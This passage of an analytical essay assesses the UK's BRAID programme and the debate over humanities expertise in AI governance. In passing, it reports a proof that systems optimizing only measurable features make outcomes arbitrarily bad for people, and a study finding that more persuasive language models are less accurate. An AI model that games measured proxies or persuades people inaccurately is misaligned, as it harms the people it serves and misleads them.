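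### Who built the safety tools

Vallor and Luger's claim about mixed teams fits auditing better than red-teaming. They say that red-teaming came from cybersecurity, which is largely a technical field. The Taskforce also listed red-teaming among the jobs of its researchers and engineers.

Auditing has more varied origins. Social scientists had long sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords and employers to detect discrimination. In 2014 the communication scholar Christian Sandvig, the artist Kevin Hamilton and two colleagues from computing and engineering proposed adapting the method to online platforms. But two computer scientists, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, carried out one of the best-known audits, a 2018 test of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. "Almost entirely"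 therefore overstates the part that mixed teams played.

### AI ethics and AI safety

The disagreement over expertise is tied to an older split between two research communities, which Tollon and Vallor describe as a public fault line. Most AI ethics researchers focus on present harms such as discrimination and fraud, while work called "AI safety" has centred on catastrophes, including the loss of human control over a superintelligent system.

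The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson objected to how this second community was setting the agenda. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. They noted that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

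Two weeks after the summit, Lazar helped bring both communities together at Stanford. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) records an argument that the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell made there, based on a proof by him and Simon Zhuang. Suppose a person cares about several independent features of the world, but a system pursues only the ones it can measure. Under mild assumptions, the system will eventually make things arbitrarily bad for that person, because it improves the measured features at the expense of the others.

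Hadfield-Menell then supposed that each person cares about a different feature. If the designers leave out one person's feature, that person ends up worse off, rather than just missing the benefits. Audience members questioned how well the proof applies to real systems, where features are often connected. Still, the proof is a technical argument for Vallor and Luger's conclusion that designers must ask whose values count.

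Some technical safety researchers also worry about the context in which their methods are used. A method that makes models obey their users will help a user with dangerous aims. Tools for understanding a model's inner workings can help engineers correct it, but can also help a company build its next model faster. Testing a method cannot show which effect will be larger, because that depends on who uses the method and why.

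The two communities have moved closer in their published work. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge past conflict but find significant overlap in what people want from AI. David Krueger, a co-author, had helped the Taskforce plan its research. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, which draws on a review of 383 papers, recommends giving priority to risks that researchers can already measure and reduce, without ignoring unlikely catastrophes.

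### Did technical bodies leave other experts out?

The Taskforce's expertise was less narrow than Vallor and Luger suggest. Its first advisory board included a practising GP, Helen Stokes-Lampard. The Taskforce also brought in the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on new forms of governance, to develop "social evaluations" of models. But it did not announce any board member as an expert in ethics, history or the arts.

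Its successor, the AI Safety Institute, hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, to lead research on AI's effects on society. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg, Summerfield and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. They found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers could not have measured how far a model changes people's minds by inspecting the model alone. They had to study people, though they did so with methods from social science rather than the arts and humanities.

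The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Tollon and Vallor object that the change narrowed its work to national security and excluded unfair bias and the protection of free speech. The persuasion study appeared after the change, so social research continued. But Vallor and Luger's oximeter example is about bias, and an AI system with a similar fault could now fall outside the institute's remit.

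AI companies have given philosophers a larger role. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution, which sets out the values and character it wants them to have. The philosopher Amanda Askell was the main author of the January 2026 version, and another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, wrote large parts of it. At Google DeepMind, the political philosopher Iason Gabriel worked with Nahema Marchal on a method for drawing rules for models from discussions among marginalised groups in the United States. The resulting rules differed in important ways from those written by developers.

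These philosophers work close to the design of the technology, as Luger and Vallor want, but they answer to their employers. In 2023 Anthropic also experimented with consulting the public by having about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a model. It then compared a model trained on those rules with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. According to Valenzuela and Harding, the two performed equally well, and the publicly guided model showed slightly less bias.

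The experiment kept only rules that attracted enough agreement, which could favour majority opinion. At Stanford, audience members also questioned whether a leading AI developer could make its choice of values legitimate through its own research. Marchal and Gabriel acknowledged doubts about whether private companies should lead such democratic projects.

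## What BRAID's fellowships and projects have shown

BRAID's supporters presented its first fellowships as a test of whether and how arts and humanities knowledge improves the governance of AI. In late 2023, while applications were open, the Scottish AI Alliance called them a chance to "understand empirically the contributions that the arts and humanities can make" in *AI, Arts and humanities research, and BRAID Fellowships*. After 17 applicants were selected, Luger said in Edinburgh Innovations' *Partnerships to build collaborative and creative AI futures* (2024) that the fellowships were "moving towards a genuine embedding of arts and humanities knowledge" in how people think about, develop and deploy AI. She hoped they would lead to "substantial strides towards a more responsible AI ecosystem".

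A project would fully support Luger and Vallor's argument if an arts or humanities method revealed something that a survey or legal analysis would have missed, and that changed someone's decision. So far, BRAID's projects have tended to meet only one of these conditions. The clearest policy change came from a project that relied mainly on consulting staff, while the project that drew most on history has had no clear effect.

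### What BRAID has funded

UKRI listed these activities in October 2026:

| Activity | Number | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping projects on what responsible AI means in fields such as education and policing | 10, costing £2.2 million | Six months from February 2024 |
| Fellowships with partners such as Microsoft, Ofsted (the schools inspectorate) and the BBC | 25 | First 17 announced in May 2024 |
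| Demonstrators | 3 | Three years from January 2025 |
| Projects shared with American researchers | 7 | Up to two years, funded in 2025 |
| Artworks for the exhibition *Tipping Point* | 7 | August 2025 |

Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects* reports three demonstrators. One is about fair futures for live music, one about immersive art and one about sustainability.

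Most of this work concerns culture. Judging by the titles in the University of Edinburgh's list, 12 of the first 17 fellowships deal with the arts, heritage or the media. Culture is a natural place for humanities scholars to start, but Luger and Vallor's argument covers AI in general, including its use in hospitals and policing. A successful project in a gallery would not show what a philosopher can add to testing a frontier model. Three of the fellowships closest to the technology are with Microsoft Research. Alex Taylor studies red-teaming from a feminist perspective, Beverley Townsend works on guidelines for medical AI, and Kyrill Potapov works on a fairer smart energy grid.

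BRAID also defines its field broadly. Edinburgh Innovations describes the fellows' humanities and arts expertise as including "data ethics, copyright law, digital design and qualitative analysis". Copyright law is also part of legal studies, and social scientists routinely use qualitative analysis. If all of these count as arts and humanities expertise, almost any success would seem to support the case for it.

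### Lessons from steamboats and smog

Bhargavi Ganesh held a policy fellowship with BRAID from January to May 2023, with support from a research programme at the UK's culture department. She studied what AI policymakers could learn from earlier attempts to govern new technology. *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem* (Ganesh, 2024) compares British responses to steamboat accidents, early civil aviation, harmful medicines, air pollution and the 2008 financial crisis. Ganesh used structured, focused comparison, which means asking the same questions about each case, including who opposed regulation and why, how the government collected information, and which legal tools it chose.

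Parliament passed laws on steamboat safety in 1846 and 1851. Opponents argued that accidents were isolated incidents, that engineers disagreed about the best solution and that regulation threatened innovation. Some also thought employers would take less care once an official body was responsible. The government recorded accidents, published its findings, and had boilers inspected and engineers certified. Similar objections now arise over AI, and Ganesh concludes that AI is not unprecedented enough to justify government delay. None of the laws she studied was perfect at first, and legislators have rewritten the rules on medicines many times.

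She recommends that governments consider a single body to record harm from AI across all sectors, and wider licensing for high-risk uses. Auditors must be fully independent, she argues, citing the failures of oversight at Enron and Boeing. She also identifies three problems that older technologies did not pose in the same way:

- Developers reuse openly available models, so it is hard to trace where a harm began.
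- AI has so many uses that it is difficult to define the illegitimate ones.
- AI makes decisions about people one at a time, which makes those decisions harder to contest, legally or politically.

The humanities did contribute something distinctive here. A survey could not have recovered what people said against steamboat inspection in the 1840s, and an analysis of current law would probably have left out the arguments that lost. Ganesh's evidence is historical, although her comparative method comes from political science and she relied on other scholars' historical research.

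However, all five of her cases ended in regulation, so they can show how governments overcame objections, but not how often the objectors were right or when a government acted too early. Ganesh acknowledges a different limitation, that building on old policies may restrict governments to the kinds of harm they already know how to address.

Her report came out in July 2024 but describes the situation in March 2023, before the government began hiring its own frontier AI researchers. It carries a notice that its findings do not represent government policy, and it is unclear what officials did with them.

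### A policy for Arts Council England

Oonagh Murphy, a senior lecturer in digital culture at Goldsmiths, began an 18-month fellowship inside Arts Council England in May 2024. The council distributes public money to the arts, and at the time it had no position on whether its 700 staff could use AI at work. The project started with a staff survey, which Murphy describes in *Responsible AI in Practice*, written with the council's technology team. Of the 254 people who replied, 110 were already using AI tools. Only 20% had taken any training in AI, and 2% felt very confident answering questions about it from people in the arts.

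Murphy then chaired a working group of staff whose views ranged from enthusiasm to outspoken criticism. Some critics were reluctant to join because they thought AI was bad for people and the planet, so the team met them to hear their concerns and persuade them that their view would be useful. The group made 47 comments on a draft of the guidance. A separate group of directors insisted on a binding policy because of the legal and reputational risks. The staff union had the environment section moved to the front. The council's executive board adopted the policy in February 2025.

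Staff felt most strongly about grant applications, which they thought required expertise and "human nuance" to assess, and they wanted the council to say so publicly. The council announced that it does not currently use generative AI to assess applications, make decisions or notify applicants, although applicants may use it when drafting.

UKRI's *Building a responsible AI framework for the cultural sector* describes this as confirmation that AI "will not influence decisions" on £600 million of grants a year. That is stronger than the council's statement, which covers only generative AI and allows for the position to change. The council had tested a tool that flagged potentially ineligible applications to human reviewers, though not on live decisions. This was one of five uses of AI it tried. It went on to consider two of the others, which write recruitment questions and case studies.

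This is BRAID's best-documented effect on decisions, because an organisation with power over public money adopted new rules. According to UKRI, the council has also created a permanent post to help the sector use AI responsibly. In June 2026 Arts Council England (2026) launched an academy on responsible AI for cultural leaders. The effect on other institutions is less certain. UKRI says that organisations including the National Gallery and Creative Scotland are "beginning to engage with and apply" Murphy's approach, which could range from reading her toolkit to adopting a policy.

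The policy is harder to credit to the humanities. Surveys, working groups and union consultation are ordinary management tools, and much of the policy deals with data protection law. The council also learned from several other bodies, including the BBC and the British Film Institute, so it might have written a similar policy without a fellow.

Murphy's best evidence for something more is her report that the project ended with the council asking why it would use AI, rather than simply how. A humanities scholar may be more likely to raise that question and to make room for people who dislike the technology. But the staff themselves made the most important value judgement, that grants needed human assessors. Murphy gave them the time and setting to make it, which a good researcher from another field could also have done.

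### Creative workers and novelists

CREAATIF, one of the ten scoping projects, examined how generative AI affects the working conditions of creative freelancers. Queen Mary University of London ran it with the Institute for the Future of Work and the Alan Turing Institute, in partnership with four trade unions. CREAATIF's *Crafting Responsive Assessments of AI and Tech-Impacted Futures* drew on workshops and surveys with 335 freelancers, including technicians, producers and translators as well as performers, writers and musicians.

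In Queen Mary University of London's *Survey Key Findings*, 73% of respondents believed that generative AI was changing the quality of work in their industries. In the university's *Key Findings*, women reported more negative effects than men, and respondents expected the future to be worse than their experience so far. The researchers also concluded that AI affects freelancers disproportionately, but the survey alone could not establish this if everyone in the sample was a freelancer, as the report suggests. The researchers want AI companies to disclose their training data and pay creators, and the law to give freelancers more protection.

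Unions and creators' groups have collected similar evidence on a larger scale. Bectu (2025), one of the four partner unions, endorsed the report and mentioned its own survey of more than 5,500 people. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a report by five creators' organisations that draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators and also calls for urgent action on their rights.

CREAATIF's more distinctive claims are about culture. The researchers argue that reliance on a few large models will make creative work more uniform, and that large amounts of machine-made content could weaken the bonds that art creates between people. A survey about lost income would be unlikely to reveal these concerns, because they depend on an idea of what art is for, which the humanities are well placed to discuss. The survey results do little to show that the predictions are right.

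Clementine Collett, a BRAID fellow at Cambridge, surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 agents and publishing professionals between February and May 2025, and also held interviews, focus groups and a forum. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 51% of the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 39% said it had already reduced their income. A third used AI themselves, mainly for tasks such as finding information. The headline's claim depends on the 258 being typical of novelists in general.

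In the discussions, the novelist Stephen May said he feared that AI would remove the "friction" and "pain" of writing a first draft and make the finished book worse. The percentages don't capture this concern, which would remain even if AI companies paid every author fairly.

Pan Macmillan, a major publisher, answered Collett's report in an open letter to its authors, *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*. In it, Lloyd wrote that the report "confirms what we already know", and she mostly restated the company's existing policies. She also misreported Collett's finding that 86% of respondents preferred a system in which AI companies must ask permission and pay. Lloyd wrote that 86% "would opt-in" if there were a licensing market, but people who want to be asked may still refuse.

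BRAID's researchers have also tried to influence the law directly. In February 2025, a group from nine universities responded to the government's consultation on copyright and AI (BRAID, 2025). It is unclear whether their submission affected the government's thinking, and legal analysis was in any case the obvious method for responding to such a consultation.

### Young people and AI in schools

The arts had a clearer purpose in the schools project. From February to October 2024, Judy Robertson of Edinburgh and her colleagues worked with young people to find out what responsible generative AI might look like in secondary schools. The project's funding was £264,677, according to the Centre for Research in Digital Education's *Towards embedding responsible AI in the school system*. The researchers used arts-based workshops, and the centre's *AI Futures for and with Young People* (2025) describes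 activities in which learners and teachers imagined the future of the classroom.

The young people wanted rather conservative futures. They hoped to protect what they saw as the foundations of education, such as hard work and trustworthiness, and to keep school apart from a world that extracts their data. Many policy proposals rely on teaching pupils to use AI wisely, which could leave children responsible for risks they expect their schools to protect them from.

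A related Scottish project used a more conventional method. In the Centre for Research in Digital Education's *Young People Co-Researchers (YPCR) project* (2025), eight pupils aged 16 to 18 ran focus groups with 50 of their peers, in collaboration with the SQA, Scotland's exam authority. They asked which tasks were appropriate for AI and what pupils thought of teachers using it. An exam authority needs those answers to write rules for coursework. Imagining a future classroom is a better way to explore what pupils think school is for, before anyone has decided which rules to write.

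Robertson's team produced a review of Scottish policy and a show about AI for school audiences, and presented its work at the Scottish Parliament. It is unclear from these outputs whether any school or minister changed their approach.

### Artworks

BRAID also commissions art, and the effects of that art are the hardest to establish. UKRI says each of the seven works in *Tipping Point*, shown during Edinburgh's summer festivals, gave audiences "a new way of thinking about AI", but it offers no evidence from the audiences. Mercedes Bunz's fellowship with Serpentine Galleries has a more specific aim. Her partner at the gallery, Kay Watson, described its commissions as "prototypes that could inform public policy" in King's College London's *Dr Mercedes Bunz awarded AHRC's BRAID Fellowship* (2024). For example, an artist who trains a model on other people's work has to settle questions of consent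 and ownership that a regulator will face later.

FRAIM, a scoping project at the University of Sheffield, combined art with policy research. A computer scientist led the team, which included sociologists and a philosopher. The team studied how four organisations were turning broad AI principles into daily practice, while the arts collective Blast Theory made an installation called *Constant Washing Machine*. The team says the project informed AI policies at the British Library and Sheffield City Council, and that a parliamentary committee cited its recommendations in a report on government use of AI.

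The two policies would be real effects, although a citation does not necessarily change anything. FRAIM's account does not separate the artwork's contribution from the research's. The installation may have helped staff think differently about responsibility, or the policies might have been the same without it. Interviews with the people who drafted the policies could help settle this.

### Researchers inside government

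Government departments have shown that they want the programme's researchers. The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* (2025), in partnership with BRAID, placed seven academics with public bodies for 12 months each, at a total cost of about £640,000. Two went to the culture department, which had supported Ganesh's fellowship in 2023. The others went to the technology department's AI policy team, the AI Security Institute, the communications regulator Ofcom and a forum where digital regulators cooperate.

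These placements put researchers close to decisions, as Luger and Vallor want. Jack Stilgoe of University College London was to work at the AI Security Institute on the government's approach to AI safety, including how to make society more resilient. His placement partly addresses Luger and Vallor's complaint that the government relied only on technical experts.

The host departments helped to write the briefs, however, and several of the briefs call for economics or market research. One fellow was to examine whether regulation makes businesses and consumers more willing to adopt AI, and another was to study how digital innovation could help regional growth. Departments that want a fellow therefore do not always want humanities expertise. A fellow whose host sets the question may also find it hard to ask whether the department should be promoting AI at all.

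### What nobody has yet evaluated

No independent evaluation of BRAID appears to have been published by December 2026. Most accounts of its success come from the funder, the universities or the researchers, who all have reasons to present it well. BRAID described its June 2025 landscape study as the first of two parts, but the second does not appear to have followed. The demonstrators still have about a year to run.

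BRAID has reason to doubt that numbers alone could show what its work has achieved. Tollon and Vallor object to counting only measurable harms, and the same objection applies to benefits such as a fairer process or a better public argument. BRAID also aims to improve the health of a whole ecosystem, which many people affect, so it would be almost impossible to isolate one fellowship's contribution to any improvement.

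But an evaluator can trace a decision without counting anything. At Arts Council England, an evaluator could compare drafts of the AI policy with the 47 comments on them to see which changes came from staff, directors, the union or Murphy. An evaluator could do the same at Sheffield City Council, or ask the culture department which of Ganesh's recommendations its officials discussed and why they accepted or rejected them. Historians routinely reconstruct decisions from such documents and testimony.
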